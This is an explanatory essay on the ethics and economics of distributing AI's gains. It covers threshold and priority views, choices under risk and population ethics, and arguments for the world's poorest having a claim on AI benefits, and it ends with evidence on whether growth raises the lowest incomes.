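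The medicine case shows that thresholds can be very important, but it doesn't show that only thresholds matter, because a utilitarian would also save the eight. Frankfurt's rule also has the same fault as the headcount, since it favours people just under the line over people far below it.

Roger Crisp fixed this in 2003 by giving priority to the worse-off among everyone below the threshold. He argued that an impartial and compassionate observer would help the badly off first but would feel no compassion for people who are doing well enough, so priority should stop at that point too. To show this, Crisp imagined giving fine wine to either ten rich people in Beverly Hills or 10,000 super-rich ones, with the same benefit for each person. He found it absurd to favor the ten rich people because they are worse off.

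Carl Knight, in *Enough Is Too Much*, replies that the example is misleading because readers think about money. Rich and super-rich people may well be equally happy, and may have more than they deserve while others die of poverty. Knight instead imagines two people alone in the world, one with 999 units of advantage and the other with 1,000, and still finds slightly more reason to help the one with 999. That intuition is not overwhelming, but it gets stronger if the missing unit results from racial discrimination.

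In 2007, Paula Casal separated two claims that often appear together in sufficientarian writing. The positive claim is that it is important for people to live above some threshold. The negative claim is that once they do, principles such as equality and priority no longer apply. When Casal argues that sufficiency is not enough, she is objecting to the negative claim. Even if everyone had enough, it would seem unfair for some people to inherit contacts and opportunities while others inherited almost nothing.

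Shields (2012), in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, defends the threshold without the negative claim. He argues that we have weighty reasons to secure enough for people, and that our reasons for helping them further change once they have it. For instance, we might think that everybody needs enough education to run their own life, and judge education beyond that by how fairly it gives people a chance at good jobs. Because Shields needs only this change in our reasons, he can accept Casal's complaint about inheritance.

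Sufficientarians must also decide how much weight to give the threshold. Most give it lexical priority, so any gain below the threshold outweighs every possible gain above it. Knight sets the threshold at 100 and compares a world where two people are at 200 and 99 with a world where both are at 100. Lexical priority favors the equal world, although one person loses 100 units so that the other can gain 1. It would still do so if ten billion people each had to lose 100. It also favors three people at 300, 100 and 100 over three at 200, 200 and 99, although one of the people at 200 would lose half of what they had.

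Crisp's version gives absolute priority only to benefits that are not trivial. Knight objects that a tiny increase in a benefit's size would then take it from counting for almost nothing to outweighing everything. Sufficientarians also have a serious objection to views without absolute priority, which is that enough small pleasures for comfortable people can outweigh one person's agony. Knight answers that a theory can make this very hard without ruling it out, and that we already accept such trade-offs. For example, Knight thinks we could justifiably build a new airport terminal that would make life slightly more pleasant for ten million passengers a year, even if a handful of construction workers would probably suffer serious injuries.

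Knight concludes that sufficientarians should give gains below the threshold extra weight, but not unlimited weight. If each unit below the threshold counts 101 times as much as a unit above it, the equal world scores higher, by 20,200 to 20,199, and the original objection applies again. If it counts ten times as much, the unequal world scores higher, by 2,090 to 2,000. Anyone who uses a threshold therefore still has to choose a weight, unless they are willing to make it infinite.

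Axelsen and Shields (2025), in *How Thresholds Matter*, suggest another way out. People might have no claim of justice to benefits above a threshold, just as they have no claim to have the state find them a best friend. The person who drops from 200 to 100 would then lose something but have no claim to be weighed. It is hard to explain why claims of justice would stop at the threshold, especially if people above it could still benefit greatly from having more.

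### When the outcome is a gamble

So far, every outcome has been certain. The effects of AI are not, and prioritarians disagree about whether to apply their extra weight before or after the uncertainty is gone. Suppose two people can each have a safe 7, or can let a coin decide which of them gets 16 and which gets 0. Each expects 8 from the toss, so each prefers it on grounds of self-interest. With square-root weights, the scores are:

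| | Weighing expectations | Weighing final results |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | √8 + √8 = 5.66 | √16 + √0 = 4 |
| Safe option | √7 + √7 = 5.29 | √7 + √7 = 5.29 |

Suppose two people can take a safe option or a coin toss that is certain to leave one of them with nothing, and both prefer the toss. A prioritarian who weighs each person's expected outcome would choose the toss and ignore that certainty, while one who weighs final outcomes would choose the safe option and overrule both people.

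Parfit defends overruling them. The safe option is worse for each person in expectation, but it is actually better for whoever would lose the toss and end up worst off. Parfit thinks it makes no moral difference that we don't know who that is.

Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve raised a harder problem in 2009. If we remove one of the two people, the other has a choice between a safe 7 and an even chance of 16 or 0. A prioritarian who weighs final results scores the gamble at 2 and the safe option at 2.65, and so refuses the gamble on this person's behalf. But nobody else has a competing claim, and the person could reasonably want to gamble. With two people, one loses while the other gains, so greater caution makes sense. Otsuka and Voorhoeve conclude that a possible loss should carry a different weight when the matching gain would go to somebody else. Prioritarians use the same curve in both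 cases, so they overlook whether the possible gain and loss belong to the same person.

Parfit first replies by adding the second person back to the case. The first person still faces the same chances of the same outcomes. If losing the toss gives them a justified complaint when there are two people, it is hard to see why it wouldn't when there is only one. Parfit adds that when we have to choose for someone we can't consult, many people think we should be more careful than that person might be. If we can ask, and the person wants to gamble, respect for their autonomy may outweigh the prioritarian reason.

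He also argues that prioritarians can accept the shift in weight. Suppose Jack can either live to 70 for certain or take a treatment that gives him an equal chance of living to 60 or 90. The treatment raises his life expectancy to 75. In a second case, Jack bears the risk of dying at 60 but Jill gets the chance of living to 90, so the treatment lowers his life expectancy to 65 and raises hers to 80. A prioritarian who gives weight to people's prospects as well as to final results can allow the treatment in the first case and reject it in the second.

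This preserves the verdicts, but prioritarians now have two things to weigh, and Parfit only partly explains how to balance them. Buchak notes that, according to Otsuka, the original worry also applies to Parfit's combined view. Buchak's relative priority avoids the one-person problem because it never requires a stranger to be more cautious on a person's behalf than that person would be.

It also matters whether people share a risk. If the coin gives either both people 16 or both people 0, each still expects 8, and a prioritarian who weighs final results still scores the toss at 4. For Otsuka and Voorhoeve, considering only these two people, this toss is quite different from the original because neither person gains at the other's expense. An AI project that would either enrich or ruin everyone together is like this shared toss, while one that would enrich some countries but not others is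 like the original.

### Whose well-being counts?

Favoring the worst-off requires deciding over what period to compare people. Parfit imagines a choice between slightly relieving a painful illness that sometimes afflicts the rich and paying for seaside holidays for the poor, where the holidays would be the larger benefit. The sick rich person may be worse off today but better off over a lifetime. Some prioritarians compare whole lives and would pay for the holidays, while others compare people at the time of the benefit and would treat the illness. In 2012, Parfit described a third group who give weight to both. The choice also affects statistics, since a medical student and a lifelong farm laborer can have the same income this year but different lifetime incomes.

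The rules also differ from ordinary speech about "helping the poor" because they are anonymous, meaning that swapping two people's positions leaves the score unchanged. Under these rules, the random reshuffle that Bostrom and colleagues describe is therefore no improvement. Anyone who thinks it is an improvement has to care about people's prospects as well as results. Parfit gives weight to prospects in a case where doctors can save Jack or Jill but not both. The two results are equally good, but he argues that the doctors should toss a coin because each patient has a claim to an equal chance.

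Future people are the hardest case, because our choices affect who will exist. Suppose the resources that keep one happy human at a level of 100 could instead support ten digital minds at 10,000 each. With square-root weights, the human adds 10 to the sum and the ten minds add 1,000. Replacing the human is therefore an improvement, and so is replacing each of the others until no humans are left. Giving more weight to the worse-off doesn't prevent this. If γ is 2, the human contributes −0.01 and the ten minds contribute −0.001 in total, so replacement still raises the sum. Oddly, at that value, adding any happy person also lowers the sum, which shows that a formula designed for a fixed population can give very bad results when the population changes.

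Total and average utilitarianism both favor replacement too. So does counting the beings who have enough, because ten of them replace one. Even maximin favors replacement once the last human is gone, because the lowest level then rises from 100 to 10,000. But maximin protects people who already exist. If making room for the digital minds shortened a human life so that its level fell from 100 to 36, the lowest level would fall and maximin would forbid it. The square-root sum would allow it, because the loss is only 4 and the gain is 1,000.

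Parfit avoids the problem by limiting the priority view to choices in which the same people exist whatever we do. He argues that we should not count possible people who never exist among the badly off, and that choices about who will exist need other principles. But one example he uses to defend priority fits this limit poorly. It compares fifteen people who each suffer a hundred years of agony with a billion who each suffer for a minute, and the two worlds contain different numbers of people.

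We could go further and say that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. Then replacing humans with happier beings would be no improvement, provided the humans lived out their lives and had no successors. But the same principle would excuse using up the Earth's resources, if doing so also changed which people were later born. Those people would have mediocre lives, but they would not have existed otherwise, so nobody would be worse off.

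## Do the world's poorest have a claim on the gains from AI?

Anyone who wants to favor the worst-off has to decide which people to compare, and that can matter more than the choice of rule. A government that used AI profits to guarantee its own citizens $15,000 a year would do nothing for anyone abroad. The tenth person in the ten-person world has $1,000 a year, and many real people have about as little. According to World Bank figures cited by Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day, or about $1,100 a year. Most of these people live in countries with no leading AI company to tax, so an income floor would help them only if it extended across borders.

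Gabriel and Kasirzadeh open their case for sharing technology worldwide with two inventions, one kept secret and one shared. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps, which could save mothers and babies in difficult births. The family kept the instrument secret for more than three generations. In 1723 the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn publicly demonstrated a similar device he had invented independently, and within ten years forceps were becoming standard. Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the three-point seat belt in 1959, and the company filed an open patent so that other carmakers could copy it without paying royalties. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite estimates that the belt has saved 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

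The seat belt was easier to share than AI, however, because Volvo made its money from cars and any carmaker could fit a belt. AI depends on data centers, electricity and usually an internet connection. Two billion people have no internet connection, so publishing a model would not be enough to reach them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh therefore accept other ways of sharing, such as subsidized access, public services that use the technology, or a share of the money it earns. Their claim covers only technologies that transform many aspects of life and promise enormous benefits, and they acknowledge that AI may not turn out to be one.

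### Human rights and basic needs

Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Latin American delegates championed it because they saw access to science as a precondition for economic development. A 1966 treaty, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, includes a similar right. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which oversees the treaty, interpreted that right in *General comment No. 25* (2020). On this reading, states must ensure access to applications of science that are critical to health and other basic rights. They should also share the benefits internationally, particularly with developing countries and people in poverty, and regulate how multinational companies under their control behave abroad. But Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann point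 out in *Innovating in uncharted terrain* that the committee's interpretation is not binding.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's first argument is moral and doesn't depend on the treaty. People have rights to adequate food, health, education and shelter. If a technology is the only way, or the best feasible way, to secure one of these rights, people who lack what they need have a claim to that technology. In urgent cases, such as the need for a drug during an epidemic, this claim can override the owner's right to exclusive control. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that AI may not yet be necessary in this sense for most uses, but they expect the claim to grow if AI becomes essential to health care or schooling, partly because what counts as a decent minimum depends on the technology of the time.

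This argument covers only people whose basic needs are unmet, so the claim ends once those needs are met. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer the objection that human rights are the responsibility of governments, not of people who build technology. On one view, governments must act first, but if they fail, the duty passes to whoever is most able to help. On another, everyone has the duty from the start, with some freedom over how to carry it out, and may have to do more when others do too little. On both views, how much an AI company has to do depends on how badly governments are failing.

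### Beneficence and the lottery of birth

A claim to anything above a floor needs another basis, and one possibility is beneficence, the duty to do good for others. Act consequentialists believe we must always do whatever has the best overall results. By that standard, a company would usually be wrong to keep a widely useful technology to itself, but many philosophers think the standard demands too much. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh therefore rely on the milder principle that we ought to do something extraordinarily good if we can do it with little sacrifice. Developers have this duty because they are often in that position. The duty applies to any kind of benefit and continues after basic needs are met.

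The obvious objection is that advanced AI is very expensive to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost should be judged relative to the benefit. If a company could provide benefits worth $2 trillion by giving up $20 billion, the cost would be only 1 percent of the benefit, but it would still be $20 billion. If a huge sacrifice counts as small whenever the benefit is big enough, the milder principle begins to look like the demanding one it was meant to replace. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that some philosophers always count the absolute cost, and leave that dispute for further work.

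Beneficence also protects the poorest less reliably than it seems to. Connecting a remote village may cost 100 times as much per person as improving a service in a city. Even if each villager gained 50 times as much as each city resident, the same money would do twice as much good in the city.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's third argument is about unfairness. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country. Luck egalitarians think that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own, and that luckier people should help correct this. On some accounts the duty falls mainly on states, and on others it also falls on individuals and companies. The duty holds whoever caused the inequality, and worse-off people keep their claim as long as birthplace gives people unequal prospects. The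 argument applies worldwide, although people born with the best prospects have only duties under it, not claims.

Critics may ask why unlucky people should have a claim to technology rather than money, which might help them more. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that access to technology shapes people's later opportunities, and that the large transfers of money that would equalize prospects aren't happening. A more basic objection is that bad luck can be unfair without giving anybody a duty to fix it. They respond mostly by appealing to how seriously we take fairness in everyday life, which won't persuade someone who doesn't share the intuition. The argument also faces Parfit's levelling-down objection, since a slump that affected only rich countries would make prospects more equal without helping any poor children.

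### Shared knowledge and shared institutions

AI developers rely on logic that goes back to Leibniz and Boole, on public research, and on workers whom other people educated. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call this inheritance the "global tree of knowledge" and argue that people who take from it should give something back. The traditional way is to publish research. When publication would be dangerous, developers can instead provide useful services or invest some of their returns in education and health.

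Libertarians object that we don't have to pay for benefits that simply come our way. A person who enjoys a neighbor's music through an open window owes the neighbor nothing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers actively gather public knowledge on an industrial scale and make commercial products from it.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh add that living contributors also deserve a return, including miners who dig up rare earth minerals, teachers, and taxpayers who fund infrastructure. Companies already pay wages and taxes, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that these payments reward everyone fairly. It is harder to see what young children or the inhabitants of remote islands have contributed. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that nobody could trace every contribution, so the best practical way to reach all the contributors is to ensure that everyone benefits. Another possible answer is that humanity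 owns the Earth's natural resources in common, so everyone should receive something when companies use them.

The claim is based on contribution rather than need, so contributors still deserve a return after their basic needs are met. But if larger contributions deserve larger returns, a subsistence farmer may have a real claim that is worth very little. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh leave open how much people should get and whether the shares should be equal.

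Rawls applied his principles of justice to a society's major institutions, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's last argument is that global institutions need a similar justification. People around the world cooperate through trade and are coerced by treaties and sanctions, and the results shape their lives whether or not they agreed to the rules. Many of the world economy's rules work against the poor. For example, trade agreements often protect industries in rich countries while destabilizing those in developing countries, and other states recognize the right of whoever rules a country to sell its natural resources.

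Everyone in this system has a claim to fairer treatment. The duty to provide it falls first on wealthy countries and others who gain most from the system, but it extends to anyone with the power to help. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that this includes AI developers, even though governments could reform the trade rules directly, because developers benefit from the system, technology strongly affects living standards, and governments aren't doing enough. Their argument is more convincing for a company that buys minerals from a corrupt regime than for one that merely has money.

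Whether the world's poorest can claim more than a minimum share of the gains from AI depends on what global justice requires. Some philosophers think it requires only a minimum for everyone. Charles Beitz and Simon Caney apply the same principles to the world as to a single country, so global inequalities would have to benefit the worst-off.

### A floor or a continuing share?

If everyone on Earth already had $15,000 a year and decent health care, and AI then doubled incomes only in rich countries, nobody would have a complaint under the human rights argument unless the decent minimum had also risen. The argument from birth would still apply because prospects would be more unequal, and the argument from shared knowledge would still apply because contributors would still deserve a return. Beneficence would still be a reason to share, though an extra dollar would do less good than it would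 if people were hungry. The argument from global institutions would support further sharing only if justice requires more than a minimum.

Together, the five arguments resemble Shields's version of sufficientarianism, in which we have weighty reasons to make sure that people have enough, and different reasons to help them after that. They don't amount to prioritarianism, because only Beitz and Caney's version of the institutional argument favors the worst-off at every level of income. The argument from beneficence depends on the size of a benefit, the argument from birth on gaps between people, and the argument from knowledge on contributions. Someone who wants AI's gains to go mainly to the poorest, even after everyone has enough, therefore needs Beitz and Caney's version or a separate argument for priority.

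Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also distinguish this claim to a benefit from a right to help govern the technology. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that many poorer countries want control over AI as well as access to it. They note that earlier benefit-sharing rarely shifted power. For example, countries that gave researchers access to genetic resources under international health agreements usually failed to get the resulting benefits, such as products for fighting pandemics. They also object that "sharing" can amount to dependence, and that calling the profits "benefits" hides their extractive sources. If the poor helped to produce those profits, paying them is more like settling a debt than giving aid.

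### Do fellow citizens come first?

Rawls did not apply the difference principle worldwide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013), he accepted a duty to help societies that are too poor or weak to sustain decent institutions, but the duty ends once they can. After that, one country could be far richer than another without injustice. Rawls thought that national wealth depends mainly on political culture and institutions, and that compensating poorer countries would fail to respect each society's decisions, such as those about saving and education. But citizens can be poor because of decisions they had no part in making, especially in the undemocratic states that Rawls accepted as decent.

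Thomas Pogge objected that nationality is as much an accident of birth as race or class, so it shouldn't determine how well people live. The philosopher David Miller, in *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality*, replies that calling national membership "morally arbitrary" assumes what critics need to prove. We don't choose our parents either, yet most of us think we owe them something. This shows that unchosen ties can create special duties, but not how much those duties reduce what we owe to everyone else. For example, parents may feed their own children first, but not with food that belongs to another family.

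Miller also has practical objections to global equality. *Does Global Egalitarianism Provide an Impractical and Unattractive Ideal of Justice?* (2008) summarizes his view that it would place unacceptable burdens on the most productive countries, undermine self-determination and discourage countries from taking responsibility for their own future. Suppose two countries receive the same income from AI, and one invests it in schools while the other spends it on a stadium. Strict equality might later require the first to compensate the second. These are good reasons to doubt that everyone must have the same, but they are much weaker against a global minimum, which Miller himself supports.

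Thomas Nagel thinks that economic justice applies only among people whose state coerces them and acts in their name. No such authority exists for the whole world, so in his view we have humanitarian duties to foreigners, such as preventing starvation, but no duties of economic justice. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel reply that global bodies coerce people too, because a country can't realistically leave the World Trade Organization. Arash Abizadeh makes a similar point about borders, which states enforce against people who aren't their citizens. These examples don't refute Nagel's position if neither kind of coercion is done in the name of the people it affects. But his position then oddly implies that a state or global body can avoid duties of justice to people by coercing them without claiming to represent them.

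Nagel, Miller and Rawls all accept some duty to people in desperate need abroad. They disagree with Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mainly about what foreigners can claim once they are no longer desperate. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that shared institutions are only one source of duties, but they don't give a rule for weighing citizens against foreigners. A government with $1 billion in AI revenue could accept all five arguments and still not know how to divide the money between retraining its own workers and building clinics abroad.

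### What may inventors keep?

In *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) defends strong property rights with one important limit, taken from John Locke. People may not acquire something if this leaves others worse off than if they were still free to use it. The owner of the only water hole in a desert therefore can't charge whatever he likes. But a medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily available chemicals may set his own terms for selling it, because others have lost nothing they would otherwise have had. By that reasoning, the Chamberlens were entitled to keep their forceps secret. Nozick also excludes losses from ordinary competition, so a call-center worker whose job went to a cheaper AI system would have no complaint under this limit.

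Nozick's theory gives inventors a weaker claim when somebody else would soon have had the same idea. He thinks independent inventors should be free to use and sell their own versions, and he suggests that patents should last roughly as long as independent discovery would have taken. Palfijn's device appeared more than a century after the Chamberlens', so this rule could justify a very long monopoly on forceps. If rival laboratories would have built a similar AI system within a year, the rule would justify a monopoly of only about a year. The shorter monopoly would help competitors, but it wouldn't require any of them to serve people who can't pay.

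Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that inventors have larger claims, but not exclusive ones. They ask how one person's invention could oblige billions of others to respect an exclusive claim, especially if some of them helped or have urgent needs. Nozick would deny that need or indirect help creates a claim. Analyzing property alone can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what we owe people we haven't harmed.

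Even someone who rejects Nozick's theory might worry that a duty to share would discourage invention. Suppose an AI project costs $10 billion and has a one-in-five chance of earning $80 billion. Investors who care only about the average return need to keep at least $50 billion if it succeeds. They would still invest if they had to give away $20 billion. If they had to give away $40 billion, they wouldn't invest, and the poor would get nothing. So the worry justifies limiting the share that goes to the poor, but not eliminating it.

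Exclusive rights can also fail to encourage the inventions that poor people need most. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights notes that patents stimulate research but steer private money toward profitable projects, which is one reason some diseases have received little attention. It suggests funding research publicly, or rewarding successful research regardless of later sales. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also want inventors to get a fair return, but leave open how large it should be and which institutions should provide it.

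## Does economic growth raise the poorest people's incomes on its own?

If economic growth reliably raised the lowest incomes, a government could let inventors keep their profits and still satisfy people who judge by the worst-off. The future with the highest total income would usually have the highest minimum income too. Economists have used decades of household surveys to test whether growth does this. The average income of poor people has kept pace with growth, but the living standard of the very poorest seems to have risen much more slowly.

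### Measuring poverty

The World Bank classes people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day, in dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. It raised the line from $2.15 in June 2025, partly because of inflation. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) explains that the change added 125 million people to the total, although nobody had become poorer. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity and Planet Report 2026* (2026) reports that 811 million people are now below the line, and that the share of people below it hasn't changed since 2019.

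Like the sufficientarian headcount, this count ignores how far below the line people are. The poverty gap turns the total shortfall into an average for the whole population, which the World Bank, in the definition given by Our World in Data (2026), expresses as a percentage of the line. A person on $2 falls short by 33 percent and a person on $1 by 67 percent. The squared poverty gap squares each shortfall before averaging, so the person on $1 counts four times as much as the person on $2. One formula covers all three measures:

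P = [sum of (1 − yᵢ/z)^α over everyone below the line] / n

Here yᵢ is a person's income, z is the poverty line and n is the size of the whole population. The formula gives the share of people who are poor when α is 0, the poverty gap when α is 1, and the squared poverty gap when α is 2.

The World Bank's Prosperity Gap covers everyone, including the rich. To calculate it, statisticians divide $28 a day (roughly the average income in a country just becoming high-income) by each person's income and average the results. *Combining Income Growth with Inequality Reduction Benefits Everyone* (Lønborg and Yonzan, 2026) gives the example of a person on $14, who scores 2, and a person on $7, who scores 4. Colombia has a higher average income than Peru ($20 a day against $14) but a larger Prosperity Gap, because its incomes are more unequal. The global figure fell from almost 13 in 1981 to 4.5 in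 2026, although it has improved by barely 1 percent a year since 2013. It is 2.5 in East Asia and the Pacific and at least 11 in sub-Saharan Africa. Because each person's score is inversely proportional to their income, the Prosperity Gap ranks outcomes just as the prioritarian formula would with a γ of 2 and income in place of well-being.

Income measures can miss other kinds of deprivation. The UN Development Programme's multidimensional poverty index counts a household's problems with health, schooling and living conditions, such as undernourishment, a child out of school or a lack of electricity. A household is poor if it has at least a third of these problems, after weighting. The index multiplies the share of people who are poor by the average share of the problems they have. GlobeChart (2026) gives the 2025 total as 1.1 billion poor people in 109 countries.

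None of these measures isolates the very poorest. Ravallion (2016), in *Are the world's poorest being left behind?*, therefore estimated the consumption floor, the lowest level at which anybody in the developing world normally lives. He couldn't simply take the lowest answer in a survey, because surveys often ask about food from only the past week or two, and the person may just have had a bad week. Instead he took a weighted average of everyone living on less than $1.25 a day, which was then the World Bank's line. The weights are highest for the people who seem poorest and fall steadily to zero at the line. If three people live on $0.75, $0.95 and $1.15, their shortfalls are $0.50, $0.30 and $0.10, so their weights are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. The estimated floor is $0.86, while their simple average is $0.95. The general formula uses two of the standard measures:

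Floor = z × (1 − squared poverty gap / poverty gap)

The ten-person world shows how these measures would change if AI made a few people very rich. The $3-a-day line is $1,095 a year, so the tenth person, on $1,000, is just below it. The table adds a case in which one of the nine starts earning $1 billion a year and nobody else's income changes.

| | Now | One person earns $1 billion | High-total future | High-minimum future |
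|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average income | $18,100 | $100 million | $90,100 | $56,000 |
| Share below $3 a day | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Poverty gap | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Prosperity Gap | 1.48 | 1.43 | 1.11 | 0.20 |
| Lowest income | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $20,000 |

The count, the poverty gap and the lowest income correctly show that the billionaire's gain did nothing for the tenth person. They don't measure how much easier it has become to help that person, or any political power the billionaire has gained. If the tenth person's income fell to $500, the count would not change, but the poverty gap would rise to 5.4 percent. The Prosperity Gap hardly changes when a single billionaire gains, but in the high-total future it improves by a quarter even though the poorest person has gained nothing.

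The multidimensional index would not register a fall in income until a family lost something the index counts. It would also miss the extra learning if a free AI tutor taught children more during the same years of school, because it records attendance and years of schooling, not learning. The consumption floor would not change if nine out of ten people at the very bottom escaped and the tenth stayed.

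### Growth and the average poor person

*Growth Still Is Good for the Poor* (Dollar, Kleineberg and Kraay, 2013) starts from the arithmetic fact that the average income of a country's poorest fifth grows exactly as fast as the national average unless that fifth's share of all income changes. If its share stays at 6 percent, for example, its average income stays at 30 percent of the national average.

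In household surveys from 118 countries, covering 299 periods of at least five years, when average income grew one percentage point faster, the income of the poorest fifth grew 1.06 points faster and that of the poorest 40 percent grew 1.00 points faster. Neither figure was significantly different from one. The poor's share of income was generally no more likely to fall in countries that grew quickly than in others.

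The link was looser in individual cases. Differences in average income growth explained 62 percent of the variation in the poorest fifth's income growth, and 77 percent for the poorest 40 percent. The rest came from changes in their share of income. In Latin America in the 2000s, average income grew by 1.2 percent a year, but the poorest 40 percent gained 2.3 percent a year because their share rose. In East Asia, inequality tended to rise when growth was faster. Yet the poorest 40 percent there gained 3.2 percent a year, more than in any other region, because the whole economy was growing so fast. East Asia's record is good evidence against judging growth by inequality alone.

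Dollar and colleagues also looked for policies that help the poor beyond their effect on growth. They tried 17 variables, including school enrollment, inflation and public spending on health, in all 131,072 possible combinations, and found very little. Faster growth in agriculture was significantly linked to a larger income share for the poorest fifth in 29 percent of the combinations that included it. But they left out cash transfers and other social benefits because too few developing countries had data on them, so their result doesn't show that redistribution fails to help the poor.

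### The lowest level

The average income of the poorest fifth can rise quickly while the poorest person gains nothing. Suppose this fifth consists of five people living on $0.60, $1.00, $1.40, $1.80 and $2.20 a day, for an average of $1.40. The economy then doubles in size, and they now have $0.60, $2.20, $3.00, $3.70 and $4.50. Their average has doubled to $2.80, in line with growth, and the number below $3 has fallen from five to two, but the poorest person still has $0.60. An average counts every dollar equally, so the better-off members of a poor group influence it most. The World Bank's *Shared prosperity constitutes both income growth and inequality reduction* makes this criticism of measures based on the poorest 40 percent.

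Ravallion found a similar result across the developing world, using about 900 surveys from 125 countries between 1981 and 2011. In 2005 prices, average consumption almost doubled, from $2.70 to $5.23 a day, and the number of people living on less than $0.87 a day fell from 1.3 billion to 423 million. But the estimated consumption floor rose only from $0.59 to $0.68 a day. Its trend growth rate was 0.34 percent a year, compared with 2.1 percent for average consumption, so it fell from 22 percent of the average to 13 percent.

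These results depend heavily on the $1.25 cut-off. Someone who moves from $0.70 to $1.30 drops out of the calculation, which makes it hard for the estimate to rise much. When Ravallion assumed that anyone in the poorest fifth might be at the floor, his estimate for 1981 fell to $0.37. On that assumption, the floor nearly doubled over the 30 years, roughly keeping pace with the average. He thinks this version is less plausible, because a larger share of people could be living at the floor in a poor society than in a richer one.

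Two other pieces of evidence support his main estimate. He compared incomes at each point of the distribution in 1981 and 2011, without using a cut-off, and found that the gains in dollars were close to zero for the very poorest. He also used countries' own poverty lines, which are higher in richer countries, to estimate the line for a country with an average income of zero. This line was $0.66 and did not rise significantly over time. The slow rise of the floor is less certain than the fall in the number of poor people, partly because surveys are least reliable at very low incomes.

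The floor has risen with growth in some places. Ravallion estimates that it rose from $0.55 to $0.80 in China between 1981 and 2008, and from $0.72 to $0.87 in India between 1982 and 2012. In today's rich countries it more than doubled as they escaped extreme poverty, which is about 0.7 percent a year if that took a century. He suspects that social protection helped, since these countries greatly expanded it after the First World War. In the average developing country he studied, only about half of the poorest fifth received anything from the public safety net, and in sub-Saharan Africa only one in five of them did.

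Later work found a larger role for growth. Margitic and Ravallion (2019), in *Lifting the floor?*, found that countries with higher average incomes have higher floors, and that most of the difference does not come through public spending on social protection. Public pensions and other social insurance raised the floor somewhat, but targeted cash transfers and similar aid added only 1.5 cents a day. Those programs were often small or failed to reach the poorest, so the figure doesn't show what a large program would do.

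The problem also occurs in rich countries. In *Social Protection and Economic Development*, Ravallion, Jolliffe and Margitic found that the floor in the United States had been sinking for 30 years while the economy grew unequally. Food stamps made up for part of the loss and helped steady the floor after the 2008 financial crisis.

### The case for putting growth first

Small differences in growth rates lead to large differences in income over a lifetime. A person on $2 a day whose income grows by 6 percent a year reaches $3 in about 7 years. At 2 percent, it takes about 20 years, and at 0.34 percent, the rate at which Ravallion's floor rose, it would take about 120.

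Growth can therefore do more for a poor person than a transfer that slows it down. Suppose a tax funds a transfer of 50 cents a day to someone living on $2 a day, and the transfer grows with the economy, but the tax cuts annual growth from 6 percent to 2 percent. The person is better off for about six years, but after 20 years they have $3.71 a day instead of the $6.41 they would have had without the tax. Anyone who cares about the worst-off over a whole lifetime, or about their children, has a strong reason to reject this tax.

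History supports the argument too. According to the World Bank's *Poverty* overview, the number of people in extreme poverty fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026, mostly because of growth in East and South Asia. *Past, Present, and Future* (Mahler, 2026) reports that periods of rapid growth almost eliminated extreme poverty in several countries, including China and South Korea. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* describes AI as a rare path to greater prosperity for developing economies when development is at its slowest in 75 years. On this view, the best thing AI could do for the poor is to revive growth.

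However, the example assumed a very damaging tax. If the same transfer cut growth only from 6 percent to 5.9 percent, the person would not be worse off for it until more than 200 years later. *End of extreme poverty* (Kharas, Faye and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of ending extreme poverty at about 0.3 percent of world output, which suggests the necessary taxes could be small. People who want growth first and people who want transfers now may therefore agree about ethics but disagree about how much a given tax would slow the economy.

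The example also assumed that growth happens where the poor person lives. Mahler reports that about half of the world's poor live in just eight countries, and that in the last decade poverty fell substantially in only one of them, India. It rose in Nigeria, Ethiopia, Mozambique, Pakistan and Sudan. From 1980 to 2019, at least 85 percent of the world's poor lived in countries that had reduced poverty over the previous ten years, but more than half now live in countries where it has risen. If every country stays on its current path, there will be over 600 million more extremely poor people by 2050, partly because populations are growing five times as fast in countries with a lot of extreme poverty as in the rest. Many of these countries suffer from war, corruption or bad economic management, which a software boom in California would not fix.

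Dollar and colleagues compare poor people's incomes with the average in their own country. Those incomes can keep pace with the national average even if the world economy grows while its poorest countries don't. Even where growth continues, it may not reach everyone. Ravallion studied countries that had already cut extreme poverty to about 3 percent of the population and found that progress in reaching the poorest then slowed. He concluded that "business as usual" would not eliminate the extreme poverty that remained.

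### What if AI replaces workers?

Growth has reached poor people mainly through work. According to Kharas and colleagues, the poor gained from more jobs, better wages and higher farm productivity between 1960 and 2010. Most poor households' only productive asset is what the World Bank calls human capital, meaning their skills and ability to work. If machines did that work, the economy could grow without poor households earning anything from it.

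Economists often discuss this in terms of labor's share, the fraction of total income that goes to people for working. A lower share doesn't necessarily mean lower wages. Suppose output per worker is 100 and workers receive 60 percent of it, so the average wage is 60. After 20 years of 6 percent annual growth, output per worker is 321. The average wage would then be 64 if labor's share had fallen to 20 percent, but only 32 if it had fallen to 10 percent.

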